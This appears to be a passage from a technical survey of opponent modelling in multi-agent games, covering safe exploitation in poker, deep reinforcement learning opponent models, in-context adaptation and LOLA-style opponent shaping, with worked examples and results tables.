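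The table uses values of p that give a worst-case loss of about 100 millibets a hand. The restricted responses lost little to any opponent and on average did about as well as the equilibrium strategy. They did better only when the player used the right one for the opponent. In 1,000-hand matches, a program that learned which of four restricted responses to use won more than the equilibrium strategy against two programs that were not used to design it. A program that chose among four best responses did badly against both.

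A model built from limited data may be accurate after a common opening and a guess elsewhere, so a single value of p doesn't suit it. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling set p separately at each information set and raise it with the number of observations there. Where there are no observations, the player assumes the opponent can choose whatever actions hurt the player most.

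### Starting from equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, build the model during the match itself. Their program assumes at first that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy and then shifts the assumption towards what it observes. At each point in the betting, the estimated probability of action a is

(5 · p*(a) + c(a)) / (5 + n),

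where p*(a) is the equilibrium probability, c(a) is the number of times the opponent chose a, and n is the number of observations. If the equilibrium raises 50 per cent of the time and the opponent has raised 3 times out of 10, the estimate is 37 per cent. At 30 out of 100 it is 31 per cent.

The program must also estimate which hands the opponent raises with. If the opponent raises 30 per cent of the time and the equilibrium raises 50, the program assumes that the opponent raises the same hands as the equilibrium except the weakest. This assumption is cautious because it describes an otherwise sensible player who is too timid. The program then plays the best response to this estimated strategy and recomputes that response every 50 hands.

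The program played matches of 3,000 hands against three entrants in earlier computer poker competitions, using an equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands. It won 807, 1,156 and 1,054 millibets a hand, while a program that played the equilibrium strategy throughout won 636, 665 and 552 against the same opponents. Ganzfried and Sandholm chose these opponents because they were among the worst entrants, and warned that a strong opponent might exploit their program heavily.

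When the program began to exploit an opponent that always raised, its winnings dropped for several hundred hands. In hand 1,006, it held a very weak hand but kept raising on the last round because its model predicted that the opponent would fold weak hands there. The opponent raised again. The program had played the equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands, and that strategy rarely raised so often. This safe play gave the program almost no observations of how the opponent responded to repeated raises, so its model assumed the opponent would respond as the equilibrium strategy does.

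Action counts also cannot show which hands an opponent plays. If half of a player's hands are strong and half are weak, and it bets every strong hand and 10 per cent of weak ones, it bets 55 per cent of the time. A player who ignores its cards and bets at random can bet just as often. A medium hand that calls wins 9 per cent of the time against the first player and half the time against the second, but only showdowns can distinguish them. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods can fail to converge to an opponent's true strategy even if that strategy never changes. The paper gives an algorithm that does converge, as long as different strategies produce different evidence and play keeps reaching the situations that matter.

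### Gambling with the opponent's gifts

Ganzfried and Sandholm argued that a player who is ahead cannot safely risk even just the winnings so far, because the lead might be luck. If the opponent has been playing an equilibrium, taking that risk could leave the player with less than the value of the game on average. They concluded that nobody can deviate from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee that value.

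*Safe Opponent Exploitation*, a 2012 paper by the same researchers, corrected this. Some mistakes by an opponent guarantee the player a gain, and the player can safely risk that much later. Suppose matching pennies has a third option that lets the column player forfeit the round and pay 1 whatever the row player does. A row player who shows each side half the time gets 0 on average from heads or tails, but 1 from every forfeit. After one forfeit, it can show heads in the next round. At worst it loses 1, and its expected total is still at least 0. Ordinary matching pennies has no such mistakes, so any lead from equilibrium play is luck.

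Folding an unbeatable hand is a gift of this kind, but the winner can't be sure of having received one because the folded cards stay hidden. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that safe methods have worked in small games, where the player knows an exact equilibrium. The paper extends these methods to approximate equilibria, which are all that players have in large games.

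Other researchers make the compromise during play, for the rest of the game. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* presents a search method that can play anywhere between equilibrium and best response, with a proven limit on how exploitable the player becomes. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that such strategies may not always be safe or increase profits. It aims for a method that protects against deceptive opponents and still profits when the opponent model is somewhat inaccurate.

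### Choosing among prepared responses

Texas hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 information sets, and a match visits a tiny fraction of them. The program in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) therefore prepares a small portfolio of responses in advance and estimates only how much each would win against the current opponent, rather than estimating the opponent's policy. With four responses, it has four numbers to learn, however complicated the opponent is.

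Bard and colleagues used records of 13 programs from a 2010 competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each. They computed a data-biased response to each program, with a worst-case loss of about 100 millibets a hand. They then built a portfolio of four responses by adding one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased the portfolio's total winnings, assuming the player could pick the best member against each of the 13 programs. This method leaves out a response that beats the same opponents as one already in the portfolio, because it adds little to the total.

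During a match, the program mixes the four responses, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated winnings. Each response keeps a weight of at least 2 per cent, so any sequence of actions that one of them might produce has some chance of occurring, and the program can learn about all four from every hand. The program also reduces the effect of luck by calculating what it would have won with other private cards, given the same betting.

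The small portfolio won 733 millibets a hand against imitations of the four programs behind it. The best single response won 606 and an equilibrium strategy 369. A portfolio with nearly all the responses won only 660, because the program needed more hands to find out which ones worked.

The 2011 competition was a harder test because its entrants had not been used to prepare the portfolio. In matches on the competition's server, the small portfolio won 317 millibets a hand against the field, which would have placed it first, ahead of a program that won 277. The group's actual entry had come third with 224. The field suited exploitation, though, since its weakest member lost 783 a hand, more than it would have lost by folding every time.

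### StratFormer

In the portfolio, people decide in advance how to combine modelling and response. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains one neural network to do both in Leduc hold'em. The network is a *transformer*, which learns which earlier parts of a sequence matter for the current one. At each decision by either player, its input includes the cards and bets it can see and how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far, both overall and in four kinds of situation. One output predicts the opponent's next action, and another gives the network's own.

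Training has two phases. At first the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, with 15 per cent random moves so that it sees replies to unusual play, and learns to predict its opponents. Then it learns to act. The training target blends the equilibrium strategy, with weight λ, and the best response to the current opponent, with weight 1 − λ, where

λ = 0.35 · max(0, 1 − ε/0.40).

Here ε is the opponent's exploitability, the most that anyone could win from it per hand in big blinds (the standard unit of stakes). For an opponent that plays a perfect equilibrium, λ is 0.35. It falls to 0.22 at ε = 0.15, and when ε is 0.40 or more the target is purely the best response. Choosing λ requires knowing ε, so this method works only in training, where the researchers built the opponents by distorting an equilibrium strategy.

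The test used 12 new opponents, covering six styles of play at two strengths each. When dealt the same cards, StratFormer won more than the equilibrium strategy against 8 of the 12. Its average gain over that strategy across all 12 was 0.106 big blinds a hand. About two thirds of the total gain came from the most extreme opponent, which raised far too often, and without it the average falls to 0.041. Against an opponent that called too often, StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium strategy by 0.171 big blinds a hand, perhaps because StratFormer bluffed a player who rarely folds.

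Caen and colleagues call their agent, StratFormer, nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it did only 0.05 worse against an equilibrium opponent. That is a weak test of safety, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to punish an opponent's mistakes. They did not measure how much an opponent designed to beat StratFormer could win.

### Planning with types on a crowded map

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy offers no such guarantee, so an agent among strangers has more reason to use types. Albrecht and colleagues value an action by averaging over the types and over what each type would do:

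E(a) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) · Σ_b π_θ(b | H) · Q(a, b),

where H is the history and Q(a, b) is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Like Carmel and Markovitch's exploring agent, this method gives an action credit for what it would reveal about the opponent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) describes a planner that can trade accuracy for speed. It looks ahead n steps while updating its beliefs, then m steps with the beliefs fixed, and estimates the rest. The solution is exact if n is unlimited, but this is feasible only for tiny problems. Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners on a grid where each agent has to reach its own goal without hitting the others. The planner doesn't know the others' goals, so it has one type for each empty cell an agent might be heading for, and mostly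 expects agents to take the shortest path there.

They also tried a simple rule with no beliefs about goals. The agent considers only moves that cannot lead to a collision, whatever the others do, and takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. An improved version goes around any agent that has stood still for a while, treating it as an obstacle. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal, with a collision counting as the maximum allowed (32, 48 or 256 steps, depending on the map). The "chasers" sometimes pursue the planning agent.

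| Setting | Ignore the others | Improved safe rule | Best planner with beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 other agent, mostly goal-directed | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 other agent, chaser | 12.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 other agents, mostly goal-directed | 13.4 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 3 other agents, chasers | 20.9 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| 49 other agents, mostly goal-directed | 182.0 | 74.6 | 119.3 |
| 49 other agents, chasers | 193.7 | 79.8 | 132.9 |

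Beliefs about the other agents' types helped a little on the small maps. With three chasers, they made the planner perform worse, because none of its types describes an agent that is chasing it. With 49 other agents, the planner couldn't search far enough ahead to benefit, even when its types were roughly right.

The improved rule does contain one small opponent model, which assumes that an agent standing still has arrived and won't move again. When all 50 agents used the same rule, they averaged 77 steps with the plain version and 209 with the improved one, probably because many agents had stopped only to let others pass and their neighbours mistook them for permanent obstacles.

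## Deep reinforcement learning: networks that infer the opponent

The planner on the crowded map needed a list of types written in advance by people. A neural network can instead learn from play which differences between opponents matter. The starting point was the *deep Q-network* (DQN), which became known in 2015 for playing arcade games. It replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an estimated value for each action, so it can handle states that did not appear in training. A plain DQN treats other players as part of the environment.

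### A gate over several experts

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, joined a second network to a DQN. The first network reads the state of the game, and the second reads features of the opponent, such as how often it has made each kind of move. They called the design DRON and built two versions. In the simpler one, the outputs of the two networks sit side by side, and the last layers compute Q-values from both. The other version has several *expert* networks, each with its own values for the actions, and the opponent network controls a gate that weights them:

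Q(s, a) = Σ_i w_i · Q_i(s, a).

The weights w_i are positive, sum to 1, and depend only on the opponent's features. If one expert values attacking at 0.8 and waiting at 0.2, and the other values them at 0.1 and 0.7, the agent attacks when the first expert's weight is above one half.

Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners also averaged their values, but weighted them by the predicted probability of each action the partner might take next. DRON's experts need not correspond to particular actions or strategies, and the network learns their weights, like everything else, from its own rewards. It can therefore adapt to an opponent without predicting its moves.

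The first test was a soccer game for two players on a grid of 6 by 9 squares. Before each game, the opponent chose at random whether to attack or only defend. Over the last ten rounds of training, the plain network averaged 0.616 points a game, the side-by-side version 0.660 and the gated version 0.675. The results against each kind of opponent were:

| Network | Against the attacker | Against the defender |
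|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| Side by side, trained on both | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| Gated, trained on both | 0.870 | 0.486 |
| Plain, trained on the attacker only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Plain, trained on the defender only | −0.272 | 0.504 |

All of DRON's gain came against the attacker. The fourth row casts doubt on the idea that the game requires adaptation. A plain network trained only against attackers averaged 0.69 over the two kinds of opponent, and the two DRON versions averaged 0.68. The opponent features helped a network learn from a mixture of opponents, but one fixed policy would have done as well.

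Quiz bowl was a better test. In this trivia game, a player can interrupt a question to answer it, and the best moment to do so depends on how long the opponent is likely to wait. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. The opponents were drawn from records of 3,610 people, and the network's input included each player's average waiting time, error rate and number of questions answered. The gated version earned 1.29 points per question and the plain network 0.95. Most players interrupted between a quarter and halfway through the question, and the plain network had adapted to them. Against the slowest players, the plain network lost 1.01 points per question by answering too early, while the gated version gained 0.56.

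He and colleagues also trained the opponent network to predict the opponent's action. In quiz bowl, this raised the side-by-side version's score from 1.04 to 1.34 points but lowered the gated version's from 1.29 to 1.00. The effects in soccer followed the same pattern but were smaller. Training on predictions helped only when the network had no other way to tell opponents apart.

### Using one's own policy as the model

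He and colleagues chose DRON's opponent features by hand. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the agent's own policy to infer the other player's goal. In the paper's games, each player has a hidden goal from a short list. The agent's network takes in the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs action probabilities. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and checks how likely each goal would have made the move it just saw.

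In *Self Other-Modeling*, an agent infers another player's goal by using its own policy to predict what it would do in that player's place. Suppose the other player steps left, and the agent would have done so with probability 0.6 if it wanted orange coins and 0.2 if it wanted blue or red ones. The agent then shifts its guess towards orange, in about ten small adjustments per turn, without changing the network's weights. The method resembles updating beliefs about types by Bayes' rule, except that the agent's own policy supplies the behaviour of every type.

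In one game, two partners collected coins of three colours. Each partner had a colour that the other didn't know, and both earned the same reward:

(coins of the first partner's colour)² + (coins of the second's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)².

Each agent needed to know its partner's colour to tell which coins to avoid. Raileanu and colleagues compared their method with an adapted DRON that learned to predict the partner's next action. This DRON predicted about half of the actions correctly, but its agents collected as many coins of the harmful colour as of the partner's. The agents that inferred goals collected clearly more of the partner's colour, though still fewer than of their own.

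In a second game, two players competed for scarce ingredients, and the agents that inferred goals won 75 to 80 per cent of games against each of the agents that didn't. An agent that knew the true goals beat them by a wide margin. In a third game, one player had to stand on a switch to open a door for the other. Inferring goals helped less there, partly because the agent needed more moves to work out the goal and often did so too late.

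The agents settled on the correct goal in 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. But the method needs a known list of goals, and it assumes that the other player acts as the agent would in the same position, so a partner that walks to the same goal in a different way could mislead the agent.

### Learning from a population

An observer can avoid that assumption by watching many different agents. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained such an observer, ToMnet, which has three parts. A *character network* turns an agent's earlier episodes into a short list of numbers, or *embedding*. A *mental state network* does the same for the current episode so far. A *prediction network* uses both embeddings to forecast the agent's next move, the object it will pick up and the squares it will visit.

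ToMnet learns what the agents in a population have in common, which determines how much it should infer from a single observation. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single move. By Bayes' rule, seeing such an agent go left once should raise the forecast for "left" from 20 to 96 per cent. In another population, the probabilities were more even, and the forecast should rise only to 25 per cent. ToMnet's forecasts closely followed the ideal ones, although it had not been given Bayes' rule or the populations' probabilities.

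Rabinowitz and colleagues then showed ToMnet neural-network agents moving through a maze. Some agents were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet distinguished the three kinds from their movements alone. It also separated the agents without memory into those that followed the walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise, a difference Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about.

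In another experiment, objects sometimes swapped places outside an agent's field of view, and the agent kept walking to where its favourite object had been. ToMnet learned to predict these mistakes, which requires separating what is true from what the agent could have seen.

However, ToMnet only observes the agents it predicts and never acts against them, so the experiments do not measure how much its predictions would help a player. It also had a full view of the maze, which the agents did not.

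LIAM, a method by Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, was designed for agents with a limited view. According to *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026), it needs the opponent's observations and actions only during training. An *encoder* network summarises what the agent itself has seen and done, and a second network tries to reconstruct the opponent's observations and actions from that summary. During play, the agent's policy uses the summary alone.

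*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that LIAM earned significantly higher returns than agents without an opponent model. LIAM works only if the other agent's actions affect what its own agent observes. If a predator moves behind a wall without changing anything the prey can see, the encoder can only learn an average over the predator's possible actions.

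### Keeping up with a learner

None of these networks represents how an opponent's policy changes from game to game. LeMOL, which Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) describe in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, does. It assumes that the opponent updates its policy once per episode, and it keeps a running description h of the opponent:

h_k = f(e_k, h_(k−1)),

where e_k is a summary of episode k. To predict a move, the model combines the description from the last episode with what has happened so far in the current one. The function f is a neural network that Davies and colleagues train on recordings of complete learning runs, in which both players start untrained and play until their policies settle. It therefore learns the typical course of an opponent's learning.

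In the test game, a defender tries to keep an attacker away from a goal without knowing which of two landmarks is the goal. Over 15 runs, LeMOL predicted the attacker's moves more accurately and more steadily than a version without the running description, and its defender did better than a standard multi-agent method. When the defender had no access to the attacker's policy in training, it still played about as well as the standard method did with that access. With an untrained opponent model, it did badly. The attacker always used the same learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how well LeMOL works against a different kind of learner.

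Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, avoid that dependence by simulating the opponent's improvement. Their agent, MBOM, first learns a model of the game itself, which predicts the next state and the rewards for any pair of actions. During play, it repeats the following steps:

1. It fits a level-0 model to the opponent's recent moves.
2. In the simulated game, it searches for the opponent's best replies to an agent that plays against the level-0 model.
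3. It adjusts a copy of the level-0 model towards those replies, which gives a level-1 model, and repeats the process for higher levels.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to weight the levels by how well each one predicted the opponent's latest moves.

MBOM averages these weights over recent moves and discounts older moves, so it can follow an opponent when it changes level. Gallego and colleagues' agents also tracked several levels at once, but in small games with a table for each level.

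One of the tests was a soccer duel between a goalkeeper, controlled by the agent, and a shooter. Some shooters were fixed, some kept learning, and some kept learning while also predicting the goalkeeper's actions. The table gives the percentage of duels the goalkeeper won:

| Goalkeeper's method | Fixed shooter | Learning shooter | Learning shooter that models the goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard single-agent method | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
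| LOLA-DiCE, which differentiates through the opponent's update | 33.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 |
| Meta-MAPG, which practises adapting to adaptive opponents | 44.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| MBOM | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |

Without the imagined levels, MBOM did worse against learning opponents but about as well against fixed ones, whose actions it could predict well enough from their past moves.

To run the simulation, the agent must observe the opponent's actions and know its rewards, which is easy in a zero-sum game. The search also takes exponentially more computation as it looks further ahead. MBOM predicts how a learning opponent will change, but it doesn't choose its own actions to influence that change.

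### Adapting with fixed weights

MBOM retrains its opponent models throughout a match. A transformer can instead adapt without retraining if its input includes the record of play so far, because its output then changes as the record grows. StratFormer used this *in-context* adaptation in Leduc hold'em.

An earlier example is TAO (Transformer Against Opponents), whose abstract *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reprints. TAO learns entirely from recorded games. It first learns to represent opponents as embeddings, then learns which actions work well against an opponent, given samples of that opponent's play. In a new match, it conditions on a window of the current opponent's moves. According to the abstract, this is equivalent to sampling an opponent from the Bayesian posterior and responding to it. Southey and colleagues did this in poker with Thompson sampling.

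How well a network can identify its opponent from past play depends largely on how much of that play fits into its input. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes this dependence as the main disadvantage of its agent, which exploits different opponents with one set of weights and no separate opponent model. With a longer record of play, the agent can distinguish more opponents, but it needs a larger network and more training.

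OMIS, also from 2024, is described by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues as a transformer that explicitly predicts the opponents' actions, then searches ahead in a model of the game before each decision. It thus combines a learned opponent model with the kind of search that M* performed with a given one. Some of the same researchers followed it in 2025 with OEOM. According to a one-sentence summary in *SOM* (2026), a paper on language-model agents unrelated to Self Other-Modeling, OEOM keeps generating new opponents during training to make the agent more robust to ones it hasn't met.

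*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier OMIS paper, found that in-context adaptation can fail completely with unfamiliar partners. It tested two general methods in a two-player cooking game. One method imitates whole learning histories, from first attempts to skilled play, and the other learns to choose the action an expert would take, given a record of play. Both trained on about 150 million steps with 80 partners that had learned by reinforcement learning. The test partners instead followed hand-written rules, and each kept the same policy for 100 episodes, which should have been long enough to learn its behaviour.

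| Average return | Imitates learning histories | Predicts expert actions | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Most of these points came from partners that could do the whole job themselves. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable partners earned 35 to 40 points even next to an agent that moved at random. With the least capable partners, the transformers earned nothing in most kitchens, and in one kitchen they lost 18 and 23 points by getting in the way. The transformers' returns did not rise from the first episode to the hundredth. Larger networks gave modest improvements at best, and eight times as much history gave no consistent improvement.

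Jing and colleagues also added the partner's actions to the input, in case the transformers lacked the evidence to identify their partners. This reduced the average losses in the worst kitchen but had mixed results elsewhere, so missing action information was not the main problem. The benchmark did not include TAO or OMIS, which train specifically to distinguish opponents, but it does show that giving a transformer a record of play isn't enough when the partners are unlike those in training.

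### What to predict

The opponent's next action is a convenient prediction target because the network can usually observe it a moment later and learn from it at every step. In rock-paper-scissors, it is the only thing worth predicting. But two opponents with different destinations may take the same first ten steps, and a network can predict all ten correctly without learning where either opponent is going.

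Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared four targets within one agent, called MIX. It has an encoder for each of them:

- the opponent's next action;
- what the opponent currently observes;
- a future state of the game;
- the total reward that the agent itself will collect over the next several steps.

During play, each encoder uses only the agent's own observations and previous actions. A gate then combines the four embeddings for the policy. It works much like DRON's gate, but weights kinds of prediction instead of experts for different opponents.

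The experiments compared MIX with LIAM, which predicts actions and observations; OMG, which predicts a future state; MeLIBA, which predicts actions; and an agent with no opponent model. The best prediction target depended on the game. In Kuhn poker, where a hand takes two or three moves, LIAM did as well as MIX. In a game about collecting food with a partner or rival, OMG did about as well as MIX when the opponents were fairly similar to one another. In a predator-prey game with a limited view, OMG did worse than the agent with no opponent model when the opponents were similar, probably because it had to predict the whole state while seeing only part of it. The differences between the methods generally grew as the opponents became more diverse.

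MIX also performed best in a soccer scenario with six opponents. When Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained agents on one target at a time, each target gave poor results in at least one of the four games. Even in Kuhn poker, the gated agent relied more on the opponent's observation, which includes the hidden card, and on future states than on the next action.

Predicting the agent's own future reward had the most influence in two of the four games. Using only the resulting embedding, a simple classifier could identify the opponent far more often than chance, even though the prediction target doesn't refer to the opponent directly. This target trains the network to keep only the information about the opponent that affects the agent's results. However, future rewards also depend on the agent's own policy, so the embedding is hard to reuse with a different planner.

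All the opponents in this study kept their policies fixed, so it leaves open which target would be best against a learner.

### When the prediction pays

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, always predicted the opponent's destination and varied the conditions. Two players collect food on an 11 by 11 grid, and each sees only the squares within two or five steps. A transformer reads the agent's past observations and outputs a map of where the opponent is probably heading, which a DQN takes as an extra input. After each training game, a program labels every step with the food that the opponent reached next.

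They then blindfolded the trained agents by setting the map to zero during play. If an agent's advantage over a plain DQN disappears, it depended on the predictions. If the advantage remains, the opponent model must have helped earlier, during training. The table shows the advantage in items of food on a map with seven items, for training settings in which both agents learned reliably:

| Opponent | Sight | Advantage with predictions | Advantage when blindfolded |
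|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the nearest food (met in training) | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Goes to the nearest food (met in training) | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Picks food at random (new to the agent) | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Picks food at random (new to the agent) | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Guards food near the agent | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Guards food near the agent | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The predictions helped against opponents with destinations of their own, but much less against one that guards the food near the agent. The agent already has its own position as input, so predicting that opponent's destination adds little. The results are averages of only three training runs, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Setting the map to zero also gives the network an input that was absent from training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather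 than the lost information.

The opponent model also helped in a way that didn't depend on predictions during play. With a simpler method that credits rewards by looking only one step ahead, the plain DQN often failed to learn. All three of its runs with the wider view ended with less than half of an even share of the food, while the agent with the opponent model never collapsed. Against the opponent from training, removing that agent's predictions reduced its advantage from 1.50 items to 0.84, so more than half of the advantage remained.

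On a second map, with closely packed food, the advantage was at most 0.23 items wherever the plain DQN learned properly. On this map, an agent that loses a race for one item has another nearby.

The transformer reads a history of observations that the plain DQN doesn't receive, so some of its advantage may come from memory. On the sparser map, Petran and Edelkamp also tested both agents with a map of the estimated positions of the food and the opponent, updated whenever either came into view. Against the opponent from training, the transformer's advantage fell from 0.90 items to 0.60 with the shorter view, and from 0.96 to 0.04 with the longer one.

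## LOLA: from modelling an opponent to anticipating its learning

An agent can predict its opponent's next move correctly and still do badly if the opponent is learning. Suppose an agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma correctly predicts that its opponent will cooperate in the next round. Its best response in that round is to defect. But the opponent then loses points and learns to defect too, leaving both worse off than if they had kept cooperating. The agent failed to consider how its defection would affect the opponent's learning.

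Foerster and colleagues designed a learning rule that takes this effect into account and named it LOLA, after the title of their paper. Researchers now use the term *opponent shaping* for choosing one's own behaviour to steer what an opponent learns.

### Three objectives

Let θ1 and θ2 stand for the numbers that determine two agents' policies, such as action probabilities or the weights of a neural network. V1(θ1, θ2) and V2(θ1, θ2) are the agents' expected returns. Agent 2 is a *naive learner*: at each update it changes θ2 by a small step Δθ2 that raises its own return, on the assumption that θ1 will stay the same. Agent 1 could choose θ1 to maximise any of three quantities:

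1. V1(θ1, θ2), its return against the opponent's current policy. Fictitious play does this, with action counts as its estimate of that policy.
2. V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), its return against the policy the opponent will have after its next step. Agent 1 works out the step once and then treats it as a fixed number. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, take this approach.
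3. V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2(θ1)), the same return, except that agent 1 recalculates the opponent's step for every θ1 it considers. This is LOLA's objective.

A small invented example shows how much the recalculation matters. A factory decides how much to spend on training a supplier, x, and the supplier decides how much to produce, y. Their payoffs are

V1 = 2y − x²/2 for the factory, and V2 = xy − y²/2 for the supplier.

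The supplier is a naive learner. Its payoff rises with y at the rate x − y, so at each update it changes y by η(x − y), where η is its step size.

If the factory responds to the supplier's current output, it spends nothing on training, because training costs money and the factory treats y as fixed. The supplier then cuts its output step by step to zero, and both earn 0. Predicting the supplier's next output doesn't help. If y is 1, x is 0 and η is 0.5, the factory correctly predicts that y will fall to 0.5, but its payoff, 2 · 0.5 − x²/2, is still largest when x is 0.

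A factory that recalculates the supplier's step for each x maximises 2[y + η(x − y)] − x²/2. Every extra unit of training raises the supplier's next output by η, which is worth 2η, so the best choice is x = 2η. The table shows where play settles when η is 0.5:

| The factory takes into account | x | y | Factory earns | Supplier earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's current output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
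| The supplier's predicted next output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own effect on the supplier's next step | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Its own effect on all of the supplier's learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, the factory does not play a best response. With y at 1, it could stop spending and earn 2 in that round instead of 1.5, but the supplier's output would then start to fall.

In the last row, the factory looks ahead to the end of the supplier's learning, when y equals x, and maximises 2x − x²/2. Looking k steps ahead gives x = 2(1 − (1 − η)^k), which is 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for k = 1, 2 and 3 when η = 0.5. An agent that looks only one step ahead, as LOLA does, underestimates its influence on the supplier. If η were 0.01, it would choose x = 0.02 and earn about 0.04.

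### What prediction alone can do

Zhang and Lesser's method improves on ordinary gradient learning even though it ignores the agent's influence on its opponent's learning. In matching pennies, suppose the row player shows heads with probability x and the column player with probability y. The row player then earns (2x − 1)(2y − 1) on average. If both players repeatedly adjust their probabilities in very small steps that raise their own payoffs, (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2) without reaching it.

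Zhang and Lesser have each player calculate its direction from a forecast of its opponent's strategy instead of the current strategy. Player 1 replaces y with y + g · ∂V2/∂y, where g sets how far ahead the player looks. They analyse learning as a linear system, whose eigenvalues in matching pennies are −16g ± 4i. If g is zero, the real part is zero and the players circle the equilibrium for ever, but any positive g makes the real part negative, so they spiral into it.

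They proved that in every game with two players and two actions each, play converges to a Nash equilibrium if g is small enough. This holds even if only one player forecasts and the other uses ordinary gradient learning. If g is too large, play can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium. The forecasting player has to know the opponent's policy and the direction in which it is changing. A practical version estimates what it needs from the player's own rewards alone.

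However, the method doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, defecting is the best move whatever the other player does, so both players learn to defect with or without a forecast. Since mutual defection is an equilibrium, this counts as a success by Zhang and Lesser's standard.

### Leaders and exploiters

Researchers had tried to steer learning opponents well before LOLA. Claus and Boutilier suggested in 1998 that an agent could accept lower rewards and keep repeating an action until its partner's counts of the agent's actions changed. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), Littman and Stone studied what they called leader strategies, which aim to make a learning opponent follow.

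They were motivated by the US government's radio licence auctions, where bidders may not talk to each other. In an example from Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million, and A and B are competing for licence 63. B bids $1.1 million for licence 37 and $13,000,037 for licence 63. A can infer from the last digits of the second bid that B is bidding on licence 37 because A is competing for licence 63, and that A can stop this by giving up licence 63.

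Littman and Stone point out that two agents that both play best responses can end up with poor results, and that stubbornness or threats from one of them can improve those results. Their stubborn strategy, Bully, picks one way of playing and waits for the opponent to adapt. In the factory example, Bully would set x to 2 and leave it there. Their threatening strategy, Godfather, remembers the last round and so can punish the opponent, much as tit-for-tat does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Godfather earned both players more than mutual defection when it played a Q-learner that also remembers one round.

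Neither strategy learns anything about its opponent. In the same year, Chang and Kaelbling, in *Playing is believing*, presented an agent that does. They argue that what an agent can achieve depends on its beliefs as well as its memory. An agent that remembers the whole history of play but believes its opponent's policy is fixed can only estimate that policy and respond to it. Chang and Kaelbling's agent instead models the opponent's learning algorithm. It estimates the opponent's current policy from recent moves, and the opponent's learning rate from how much that policy has changed.

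The opponent uses *policy hill-climbing* (PHC), which shifts its probabilities by a fixed amount each round towards whichever action currently looks best. In matching pennies, the agent exploits it in a two-phase cycle. Suppose that the agent wins when the coins differ, that it has been showing heads, and that the opponent shows heads half the time and is learning to do so more often. The agent moves gradually from heads towards tails, at the opponent's own learning rate, and loses a little on average. When the agent reaches 50 per cent heads, the opponent has reached 100 per cent. The agent then switches entirely to tails in a single round and wins on average until the opponent is back at 50 per cent heads. It then repeats both phases with heads and tails swapped.

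If the opponent shifts by 0.001 a round, each phase takes 500 rounds. The agent loses about 83 points in the first phase and wins 250 in the second, an average gain of one sixth of a point a round in a game whose value is 0. In an experiment, the agent earned about 0.08 points a round against WoLF-PHC, a version of PHC that learns faster when it is losing. It earned less than one sixth of a point because it had to estimate the opponent's policy and learning rate, using windows of 5,000 rounds.

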